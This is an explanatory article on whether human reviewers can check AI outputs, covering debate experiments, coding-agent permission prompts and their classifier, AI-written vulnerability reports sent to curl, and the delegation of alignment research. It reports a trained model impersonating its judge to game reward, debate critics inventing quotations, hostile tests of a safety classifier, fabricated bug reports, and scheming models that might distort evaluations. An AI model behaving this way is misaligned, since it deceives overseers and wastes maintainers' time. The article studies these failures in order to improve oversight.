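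### When overruling the model pays

Suppose a model is right with probability q, and reviewers correct a share c of its mistakes and lose a share w of its correct answers. Their accuracy is q·(1 − w) + (1 − q)·c, which is higher than q only if

c / w > q / (1 − q)

When the model is right 75% of the time (q = 75%), reviewers are useful only if they are more than three times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. The participants in Study 1 were about twice as likely, which would be enough only if the model were right less than about 68% of the time. If the model is right 95% of the time, reviewers have to be more than 19 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer. So as models improve, reviewers need to become much better at telling right answers from wrong ones to remain useful.

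Earlier research is consistent with this. Recchia and colleagues report that a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Teams typically lost accuracy when the AI was better than the person and gained accuracy when the person was better. But the experiments from 2022 and 2023 did not show the overall loss.

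In Study 1, GPT-3.5's original answers were right 75% of the time overall and about 80% of the time when the participant ended up agreeing with them, so knowing that a reviewer had approved an answer raised the probability that it was right by only about five percentage points.

### Twenty minutes of research per question

The participants in Study 2 had more time, better pay and access to the internet. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to each answer 48 questions on the same subjects as before, over several weeks. For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each answer, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4 to help people check its answer. Again, 75% of GPT-4's answers were correct.

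Before seeing GPT-4's answer, participants typically gave the correct option a probability of about 54%. After their research, they answered 74% of the questions correctly without the list and 73% with it. About 16 hours of research per person produced no better results than accepting every GPT-4 answer would have. In the first wave of participants, those with the list did slightly worse (72% against 74%). This gap disappeared in the second wave, whose members earned a $15 bonus for most of the questions they got right. The lists were also not very good, since specialists thought only about 40% of the suggested questions were likely to help.

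The participants' scores were unusually similar. If each answer had an independent 74% chance of being right, scores on 48 questions would have a standard deviation of about six percentage points. Among participants without the list, the standard deviation was four, as one would expect if most of them gave the same answers, presumably GPT-4's. Ten other people who did the research without any AI help averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. The best two got 88% and 90%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while another got 50%.

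Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answers after their research, even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, and people may have become more confident in its conclusion each time they confirmed one of them. For example, a legal answer can quote a rule accurately but apply it to a case the rule doesn't cover. Someone who looks up the rule will find that it exists and may then trust the answer more.

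That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out another. Someone who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident in a wrong answer as they learn more, so something misled these participants. But GPT-4 may have got some questions wrong because the available material on them is misleading. If so, an unbiased reader could have made the same mistake. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to compare how people judge those questions with and without first seeing the AI's answer, and ten people without AI help are too few for that.

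Recchia and colleagues suspect that reviewers may be biased even if they never see the model's answer. If reviewers can guess what a generally reliable model would say, the guess may influence them before they start checking.

### Knowledge that the model lacked

In an earlier experiment, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who talked to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone. They suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. In Study 1, Recchia and colleagues taught their participants the same techniques, but without the same success. They then reanalysed the 2022 data to find out why.

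On MMLU, a set of exam questions that test factual knowledge, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got a question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If cross-examination had produced the gains, one would expect the opposite. Recchia and colleagues think many people simply answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

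That strategy can beat the model even if the person can't catch its mistakes on unfamiliar subjects. Suppose a person knows the answers to 30% of the questions, and the model is right on 75% of them, whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 30% + 70% × 75% = 82.5%. The 7.5-point gain comes entirely from questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the gain shrinks to 1.5 points. It would shrink even more if the model's remaining mistakes were mostly on subjects that few people know, which are the subjects where people most need a reliable way to check an AI.

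The reanalysis has weaknesses. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, whatever strategy people use. The pattern also didn't appear on QuALITY, a reading test where people working with the model had again beaten the model alone. Deferring to the model when in doubt may therefore explain the gain on factual questions, but probably not the gain on reading.

### The effect of a label

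People have low expectations of AI at some tasks, and these can bias them too. *The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial story in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage. In experiments from 2025, 556 people and 13 AI models chose which of two versions better matched a given style, such as a sonnet or a Cockney monologue. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct ones, and some saw swapped ones.

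| Share choosing GPT-4's version | No labels | Correct labels | Swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% |
| AI models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved people's choices by 13.7 points and the AI models' choices by 34.3 points, always towards the version with the human label. Replacing human reviewers with AI judges would therefore have made this bias worse. The human label named Queneau, a celebrated writer, which might explain part of the effect. Haverals and Martin also tested the AI models with the plain labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored" and found a bias about as large, but they did not repeat this check with people. In Köbis and Mossink's experiment, telling people which poem was GPT-2's made no measurable difference to their preferences, so the effect in people evidently varies in size.

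Hiding the labels is an easy remedy when a reviewer is comparing two texts, but it is less practical when someone is checking an AI assistant's work, because they already know where it came from.

### Four reviewers, one AI critique

An AI can also influence reviewers by choosing which points they consider. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, had ChatGPT 5.1 write a detailed critique, without a score, of a paper that a leading AI conference had rejected. Four recruited researchers used the critique to rate the paper, and two also chose to consult the paper itself. The four ratings were 5, 5, 5 and 6, where 5 is just below the conference's acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it. The conference's own reviewers had given the paper 3, 6, 6 and 8.

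Wang and colleagues suggest anchoring, or staying too close to the first information one receives, as one possible explanation for the narrow range. The critique listed many strengths and many weaknesses, which may have drawn everyone towards the middle. But with one paper and four people, the narrow range could easily be due to chance. The recruits may also have been cautious because they had not studied the paper closely.

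If anchoring was the cause, the ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 6 are weaker evidence than four independent opinions would be, because all four reviewers could have missed a serious flaw that the critique left out. All four said the task was easier than ordinary reviewing, and three thought it improved the quality of their reviews. When Wang and colleagues asked ChatGPT to rate the paper from its own critique, it gave an 8 and found no fault with the critique.

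### Debate between two AIs

Many researchers hope to counter such biases with debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AIs argue for opposite answers, and a judge who may know much less than either decides which is right. The judge has no single AI verdict to defer to and hears objections that might otherwise never come up. Debate works only if lies are harder to defend than to refute.

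Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate can correct mistaken beliefs. They chose ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, and arranged the groups so that about half of the judges started with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated in three short turns each, one arguing for a true statement and the other for a false one. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, a single copy argued for either the true or the false statement and answered the judge's questions. Accuracy in that group went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

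This is the best recent evidence for debate with human judges, but it is fairly weak. Going by the percentages, the debate group had 92 judges, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Their final accuracy has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way, so even after the debate they may have done no better than chance. Their final accuracy was also not clearly higher than the comparison group's.

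An overseer could improve on this by using the judges' confidence. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts and gave more weight to those made with more confidence, accuracy reached 65.3%. Individual verdicts with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of verdicts met that threshold. Letting judges discuss a debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

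Debate worked less reliably with AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which narrowly missed statistical significance, and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief, then had groups of three discuss the debate. When only one copy in a group had the right answer, it gave that answer up 26% of the time. When only one had the wrong answer, it corrected itself just 18% of the time. In groups of different models, the lone member gave up a right answer 19% of the time and corrected a wrong one 26% of the time. The mixed groups also had varied personas, so the improvement may not come only from mixing models.

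Other experiments help explain why the results differ. Carro and colleagues note that debate has done well when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see, because the judge then learns something new from the arguments. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and colleagues, 2024) found mixed results without such hidden information. When the AIs could choose which answer to defend, however, judges accepted wrong answers less often in a debate than when a single adviser argued for them. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, report that debate beat a single adviser on code, logic and mathematics, but only if the judge was capable enough. Their results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) fit the idea that the critic also has to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.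 If both conditions hold generally, debate can help judges assess answers they couldn't assess alone, but only if they can follow the arguments.

Debaters may not need to respond to each other. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), judges did almost as well with two independently written arguments, one for each side, as with a debate. The two arguments in Recchia's Study 1 were of this kind, and they too seemed to help people when the model was wrong. Showing both sides may therefore provide much of the benefit of a debate with less work.

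None of these results shows that people judging a debate would do better than people who simply accept a good model's answers. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using any oversight method had outperformed judges shown only the answer a modern frontier model had chosen itself. The experiment by Carro and colleagues doesn't make this comparison, because its single adviser argued for assigned statements, including false ones. Trusting such an adviser is a much worse strategy than trusting a usually reliable model.

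Debate may be more useful in training, where a model can learn to win approval without getting better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve mathematics problems, with a smaller Gemini model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained such comments, and its accuracy fell as its reward rose. When they also trained the model to criticise its own solutions, accuracy peaked slightly higher, at 74.7% instead of 72.6%, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, but such answers would not be available for the problems that most need oversight.

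The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote very long critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave little room to explain a subtle error. With a weaker judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution it was attacking, although the solver still became more accurate than it did without a critic. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. They did not test human judges, who may have different weaknesses.

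## Reviewers who see too much: permission prompts and bug reports

The freelancers in Recchia's second study spent about 20 minutes on each answer, but people who check AI outputs at work often have only a few seconds per item. A coding agent that asks for permission before it acts can send one user hundreds of requests a day. The maintainers of some open-source projects now get AI-written reports of security flaws faster than they can deal with them.

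### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic designed Claude Code, its coding agent, to ask users before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic thinks this high rate suggests many people are approving by reflex.

They may be, but the approval rate alone can't show it. Suppose one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer who rejects only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%, almost the same as the 100% approved by someone who never reads them. Users who reject 3% are rejecting far more than safety would require in this example, presumably because they often want the work done differently. They also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task. So people don't approve everything they see, although a plan gives them much more to disagree with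 than a command that lists some files.

The 97% also leaves out every request that users have chosen not to see. A February 2026 Anthropic study found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% among people with about 750 sessions, as The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports. Anthropic interprets this gradual rise as growing trust. But the study, which The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces, adds that Claude Code asked about every action by default, so part of the rise may be people finding the settings they prefer. By mid-2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

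### One dangerous command per session

Measuring how well people catch dangerous commands requires knowing which commands are dangerous. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and had them work on code in a test environment. They knew that somebody was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic gave the same commands to its automatic check, an AI classifier that blocks risky actions without asking the user. Its published totals imply the following results:

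| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check missed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89.0%) | 116 (11.0%) | 1,053 |

Stopping every command that either the tester or the check flagged would have caught 943, only six more than the check alone. If the two had erred independently, testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed. These commands seem to have been harder for people too, so the testers added little to the check.

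Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue probably explains some of the drop, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the testers who reached 50 may have been less careful from the start.

In this experiment, a company tested its own product, and real users may well do better because they have their own files to lose. Anthropic's article also doesn't report how often the check blocked harmless commands, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, 13.6% is so low that approval by a busy user would be a strong safeguard only if these problems had distorted the result a great deal.

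### How curl lost control of its inbox

curl is a tool for transferring data over the internet, with many billions of installations. In 2019 the project began paying rewards for reports of security flaws, and by July 2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities. By then AI had made it easy to write a plausible report without finding anything. Stenberg (2025), in *Death by a thousand slops*, put the share of genuine vulnerabilities among that year's reports at about 5%, and the share of AI "slop" at about 20%. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, later showed one such report in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026). The function it blamed did not exist, and the crash and the debugging session were inventions.

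If one person needs 30 minutes to check a report and five in 100 reports are valid, reviewers spend 10 hours for each valid report. The curl project spent more time than this because each report occupied three or four members of its seven-person security team, for half an hour each and sometimes up to three hours. If four people spend half an hour each, a report takes two hours of their combined time, or 40 hours per valid report at the same rate. Some of those people had only about three hours a week for curl.

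The maintainers first tried to discourage bad reports. According to LWN, a form required reporters to declare any use of AI, which worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. Banned reporters could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little. On 1 February 2026 the project ended the rewards and left HackerOne, the platform that had handled the reports.

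curl returned to HackerOne in March because GitHub had not worked well enough as a replacement, and found that the slop had gone. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of confirmed reports at 15–16%, as high as before AI or slightly higher. Stenberg mainly credits better tools, according to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*. Ending the rewards may also have helped, but the two changes came so close together that we can't tell from curl's experience how much each contributed.

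Better reports didn't mean less work, because there were more of them. In May, Willison (2026), in *The pressure*, quoted Stenberg as saying that curl was getting more than one a day. At two hours per report, the change looks like this:

| | Reports per week | Confirmed | Hours of checking per week | Hours per confirmed vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 2 | 5% | 4 | 40 |
| Spring 2026 | 7 | 15% | 14 | 13 |

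Each confirmed vulnerability takes a third as much time, but the team spends more than three times as long checking reports in total. Two hours per report is probably too low for the newer ones. A reviewer can quickly dismiss a report about a nonexistent function, but with an accurate report they have to work out whether an attacker could exploit the bug, which is harder. In his October slides, Stenberg said the work takes hours to days per issue. If the average rose to six hours, each confirmed vulnerability would again take 40 hours.

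In October the curl project received about ten reports a day for several days (Stenberg, 2026, *Daniel's week*). A full week at that rate would take 140 hours to review, even if each report took only two hours. From 26 October, curl asked people to submit low- or medium-severity flaws in public, so that outsiders could help to assess and fix them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) admits that this doesn't reduce the work per report and gives attackers slightly more time. In *ignore the slop*, Stenberg (2026) replied to the many people who had advised the project to ignore AI reports altogether that the reports are now typically accurate, and that ignoring a real flaw leaves users exposed no matter who found it.

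### Thirty-eight thousand candidate flaws

Anthropic has run into the same limit in using its models to search open-source software for security flaws. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidates, of which outside security firms had reviewed 6,376. Anthropic (2026) calls this human review the rate-limiting step. At 30 minutes each, one person would need about nine years to review the remaining 31,590.

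Anthropic keeps a public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. In November, Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 flaws in it that were marked as fixed and another 4,866 that had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed. On this count, maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws reported to them. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes the 4,866 as almost 13% of the valid entries, but they are 92% of the valid entries and 13% of all the candidates.

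That is too pessimistic, because Anthropic's own total of patched flaws was 629, or 12% of those reported. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while only 217 are marked "fixed" in the ledger. Many reports were also recent. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity shows that 4,613 of the ledger's 7,349 entries had appeared since early September. But the number marked as fixed rose by only 15 in the same eight weeks, so it is hard to believe that maintainers were keeping up. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the article's harsh tone but doesn't explain these numbers.

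Anthropic also reports that 94.2% of the reviewed candidates were "true positives". curl's maintainers got a very different result in November, when Anthropic's scanner sent them 45 supposed vulnerabilities at once. According to Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, they confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and one was completely wrong because it proposed replacing correct code with code that would have created the flaw it warned about.

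The two results are closer than they look, since 41 of the 45 reports (91%) pointed to a real problem, not far from 94.2%. Anthropic's definition, in *About this dashboard* (2026), counts duplicates and bugs that the maintainers don't intend to fix. A project deciding whether to warn its users needs to know whether a bug endangers them, and by that standard only 11% of the reports were right. curl had recently become stricter about what it counts as a vulnerability, so that percentage would have been somewhat higher a year earlier.

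In October, Anthropic began offering open-source projects vulnerability scans whose results the maintainers check themselves. It wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings. Of the 5,087 flaws it had reported by November, 3,225 had gone to maintainers without independent review. Some maintainers had asked for this, but it shifts the checking to people who often have even less time.

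### Long watches and rare targets

Psychologists have long known that people get worse at monotonous checking. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments in which people watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours. It moved in equal steps, except for 12 double steps each half hour, which they had to report. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and between 26% and 28% in each of the other three.

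People also miss more when there is little to find. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner and answer "nothing there" more readily. This is a sensible way to reduce total mistakes when that answer is nearly always right, but it is a bad policy if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm.

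People may miss more targets when targets are rare partly because they answer in haste. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that this effect largely disappeared in their task when people could correct their last answer. But it also affects professionals. In 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe reported that radiologists missed about 30% of cancers when the researchers mixed the test cases into ordinary screening work, where cancer is rare, and about 12% when half of the cases in a session showed cancer.

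A dangerous command among hundreds of harmless ones is also a rare target, so we should expect similar misses. But spotting an object in a picture differs from working out what a command will do, so the miss rates from these experiments don't apply to commands. Anthropic's testers missed 86%, far more than the volunteers in any of the experiments, probably in part because Wolfe's volunteers knew exactly what they were looking for.

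### The hungry judges

Popular accounts often attribute such results to "decision fatigue", the idea that each decision reduces the capacity to make the next one. The usual example is Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso's 2011 analysis of 1,112 Israeli parole rulings. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero at the end, then returned to about 65% after a meal break.

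The order of the cases was not random. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out the same year that prisoners without a lawyer, who usually do worse, tended to come last before a break. In 2016, Andreas Glöckner showed with simulations that judges who avoid starting a long case just before a break could produce much of the pattern, because favourable rulings take longer. Also in 2016, 23 laboratories with more than 2,000 participants tested the broader theory that self-control runs down with use, and found an effect close to zero. The parole rulings are therefore poor evidence that a person overseeing an AI will do worse just before a break. The results on long watches and rare targets are unaffected, because they don't depend on the self-control theory.

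### Effort and attitude in checking AI suggestions

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,784 online workers on checking suggestions that supposedly came from an AI but were written by the researchers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with a suggested statement, such as that a company's emissions in a given year were 533 tonnes, and marked the statement as correct or incorrect. The researchers scored only the last seven tables, where four of the suggestions were wrong.

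Half of the workers had to supply the right value whenever they marked a suggestion as incorrect. They objected less often than the other workers and missed more errors, as one would expect if people avoid extra work. But they also rejected fewer correct suggestions, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%. The extra step may have made them object only when they were sure. That is still worse for an overseer who is more concerned about missing errors than about rejecting correct suggestions.

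Workers with a negative view of AI caught more errors and were more accurate than those with a positive one. More than half of the suggestions were wrong, though, so someone who rejected all seven would have scored 57%, not far below the average. Suspicion helps under those conditions, but overruling a model that is usually right can lower accuracy, as it did in Recchia's first study. Beck and colleagues also had attitude scores for fewer than half of the workers.

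Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of workers made no measurable difference, and neither did showing workers three correct or three wrong suggestions at the start. The kind of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of wrong digits but only 31% of the errors that took knowledge of the reporting rules to spot, and more attention wouldn't have helped much with the latter.

Ten tables are too few to show fatigue, and the software did not record the order in which each worker saw the last seven. Practice can also counteract fatigue, as it seems to have done for the fact-checkers in Jain and colleagues' experiment. Apart from the drop among Anthropic's testers, there is very little direct evidence on how accuracy in checking AI outputs changes over hours or weeks.

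### Asking less often, planting errors and taking turns

The simplest remedy is to ask people less often, about things that deserve their attention. Running the agent in a sandbox, where it can do little damage, makes many requests unnecessary. In *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic calls this safe but laborious, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Users often reject plans, which suggests that they engage more with a few large decisions than with many small ones, though it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step in a plan. Asking less often can't be enough by itself, since testers missed five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session. curl has applied the same idea to contributors, who may now have only two proposed changes open at a time.

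Planting errors has better experimental support, at least for visual search. Airport scanners add images of fake weapons to scans of real luggage, partly to keep staff alert. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses when targets became rare again. Planted errors can also be used to measure how much a reviewer misses, which an approval rate can't. But reviewing them takes time. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, raising the share to one in ten means adding 110 fake ones to every 1,000 requests. The fakes also have to resemble real dangerous requests, or reviewers will learn to spot only the fakes.

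Rotation helps with long watches. Mackworth found that people who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest kept up their early performance. Nobody seems to have tested rotation on people reviewing AI outputs. It also requires spare reviewers, which an overloaded team of seven doesn't have. The curl project is trying to find some by opening reports to the public.

### Screening before people look

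An automatic check can reduce the number of items a person has to review and raise the share of them that are real problems. Suppose ten of 10,000 commands are dangerous, and a check flags 89% of those and 1% (an invented figure) of the harmless ones. A person who reviews only the flagged commands sees about 109, and about one in 12 of them is dangerous. But about one dangerous command goes through unseen. Willison accepts that such a check is better than constant requests for approval, but he stresses the 11% that it misses and worries most about attackers who hide instructions in the material an agent reads. When Apollo Research, a safety company, tested the check with deliberately hostile examples, it missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic had strengthened it.

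The benefit also depends on what happens to a flagged command. If it goes to a person who approves 86% of the dangerous ones, most of the check's benefit is lost. Anthropic's system usually has Claude look for a safer route or ask the user directly. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it can go back to asking the user to approve each action. Some of those sessions will have stalled because of false alarms, but others will be those where a tired user's approval is most dangerous.

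Checking bug reports carefully before sending them seems to help. KIberblick runs its own AI search for flaws, verifies each one before reporting it, and says that projects have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. That figure is self-reported, and the scale is tiny. Even without the verification, 120 reports across 15 projects would be easier to handle than Anthropic's thousands.

Automatic screening can already establish a lot about a bug report, such as whether the crash it describes happens. The reports that Anthropic's scanner sent to curl came with code to reproduce the problems, and nine in ten described real ones. Many involved combinations of settings that no user was likely to try. The maintainers still had to do days of work to decide which of them could hurt somebody.

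## Choosing among AI proposals for safety research

In a leading plan for AI safety, AI systems would do much of the research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), and people would pick out the results worth using. The plan relies on people recognising good proposals. People can check a bug report by running the code to see whether it crashes, but they often have nothing to run when they assess a proposal for keeping a future AI system safe.

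### Leike's argument

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, put the plan forward in 2022. It has five steps:

1. People may be unable to work out by themselves how to align very capable AI.
2. An AI system about as good at research as the best human experts could produce far more ideas than they do, because it works faster and can run in many copies.
3. People find it easier to recognise a good alignment idea than to come up with one.
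4. They can therefore select the good ideas, and train the system on their judgments, even if it is not fully aligned.
5. Those ideas help to align a more capable system, which can do the next round of research.

Most of the dispute is about the third step. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) defended it with an example from programming. If an AI writes an entire code base, a person will miss many bugs. But if a second AI points to a line and gives an input that makes it fail, the person only has to check that one claim. Leike thinks the same is true of academic research, including alignment research. An assistant would look for flaws in each proposal, and people would confirm or dismiss what it found.

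The example supports rejecting proposals better than it supports accepting them, because confirming some flaws doesn't show that there are no others. Suppose one proposal in 20 is sound, and for 90% of the unsound ones the assistant finds a flaw that people can confirm. If people reject those, only about 34% of the remaining proposals are sound.

Leike acknowledged that an AI trained on human approval would have an incentive to write proposals that look good but have fundamental flaws. He also said a core difficulty is knowing which proposals people can fully evaluate, even with help. But he found it implausible that good alignment ideas are no easier to recognise than to invent, because then whoever had one could never convince anybody else, and everyone would have to think of it independently.

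Critics replied that the opposite problem is more likely, because informal arguments persuade too easily and a bad proposal may win agreement as readily as a good one. One critic cited AES, a widely used cipher, and guessed that designing it took perhaps a tenth of the effort that cryptographers had spent learning which attacks a cipher must withstand. They still can't prove that it is secure. A defender answered that recognising a good cipher is still easier than designing one. Both could be right, since researchers in an experienced field may judge a new design quickly using expertise the field has already built up, but alignment research is much younger than cryptography.

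### Refrigerators and specialists

John Wentworth, who also disputes that checking is easier in general, expects delegation to fail because the people commissioning safety research from AI don't know what to look for. He thinks that if he thoroughly researched almost any object in his house, such as the keyboard or the refrigerator, he would find a defect that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. For example, a badly placed screen can cause neck pain for months before its owner makes the connection. Manufacturers have little reason to fix what buyers don't notice. Wentworth expects the commissioned research to have the same sort of hidden defects.

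Defenders of delegation point out that the refrigerator is far better than one its owner could build. A person who can't make a water bottle can still tell whether it leaks. Some also objected that Wentworth had misdescribed Paul Christiano, the main target of his comparison, who holds that checking is usually easier than producing, not that it is easy.

Wentworth answered that the plan won't work if people's survival depends on an AI system having even one property they can't verify. This is a good objection to delegating the whole problem, but a much weaker one to delegating pieces of research whose failure would only waste time, which is probably true of most research.

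Leike's other defence was that people supervise specialists all the time. Patients choose surgeons, and company heads have to judge the work of departments whose skills they lack. He conceded that people do this worse as the tasks get harder, and doubted that anyone has a good system for telling which economic policies work. Surgeons also differ from AI models in that patients rely on a surgeon's training, licence and record, and hardly at all on assessing the surgery themselves.

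### Judging the work and judging its source

Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, describes this difference as output-focused versus process-focused evaluation. A reader checking the accuracy of a physics textbook can study its claims (the output) or look into the authors' reputations and the peer review (the process). Most real evaluation combines the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent and the suspect seems unable to invent such a good story. The same alibi from a superintelligent suspect would be almost worthless as evidence.

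A manager's code review may catch honest mistakes but miss bugs that an employee has deliberately hidden. That review is good enough if the manager has other reasons to trust the employee. Researchers usually have such reasons to trust their colleagues but often lack them for an AI. People who can judge a colleague's proposal well enough may therefore be unable to judge an identical one from a model.

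Carlsmith suggests using experiments to get evidence about the process that produces a proposal. For example, if people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on difficulty 1 and test it on difficulty 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust it on difficulty 3. They can also examine a model's internal workings for signs of deception. Carlsmith warns that a scheming model could distort the experimental results, and perhaps also what people find in its internal workings.

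Carlsmith also divides research by how people evaluate it. People can judge some work by a number, such as a model's error rate. In ordinary science they have experiments and mathematics, which have let experts agree on a great deal over time. They can evaluate what he calls conceptual research only by thinking and arguing, as they do in philosophy or when forecasting the distant future. He is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that experiments can constrain, and most worried about conceptual alignment research, which includes threat models and overall safety strategies.

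### Ten researchers, 135 proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected the best available data on how well experienced people can tell good safety proposals from bad ones. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for experimental safety research in answer to 45 questions, such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. For each question, four of them scored the three proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

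Baig and colleagues then checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the pair that researcher had not talked to. Random choices would match half the time.

| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

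Discussion alone did not raise agreement, and the drop from 53% to 49% is within the noise. Keeping only strong-confidence judgments raised agreement to 59%, and combining this filter with discussion raised it to 68%. Discussion may help people learn which of their opinions they can defend, which would make their strong confidence more informative afterwards. But the 68% is based on only 65 of 353 comparisons. For the other four fifths, one expert's preference was almost no help in predicting another's.

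Recordings of the discussions help to explain why. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can fix these problems. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. An hour's discussion of 15 proposals is unlikely to settle these disagreements.

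The task was hard in ways that a real research programme could partly avoid. Each researcher had about six minutes to read each proposal and four to discuss it. An AI pipeline had already generated many more proposals for each question and discarded most of them over several rounds of best-of-n, so the remaining proposals were probably closer in quality than a random set. But all the proposals were for experiments, which Carlsmith considers the easier kind of research to evaluate, though the researchers had to judge the experiments before anyone had run them.

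Baig and colleagues built a test for AI models using only pairs in which a researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points higher than the other. After they also limited how often any proposal could appear, 92 pairs remained. They estimate that other researchers agree with the preferred answer 77% of the time. A more conventional calculation gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

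### Agreement and correctness

Nobody carried out the proposals, so no one knows which was better in any of the 92 pairs. The 77% measures agreement, and researchers' accuracy could be higher or lower. If each pair has a right answer, and two researchers independently find it with the same probability a, then

chance that they agree = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement of 77% then implies that each person's accuracy, a, is about 87%, because two people disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. The 53% agreement on the unfiltered judgments would imply an accuracy of about 62%.

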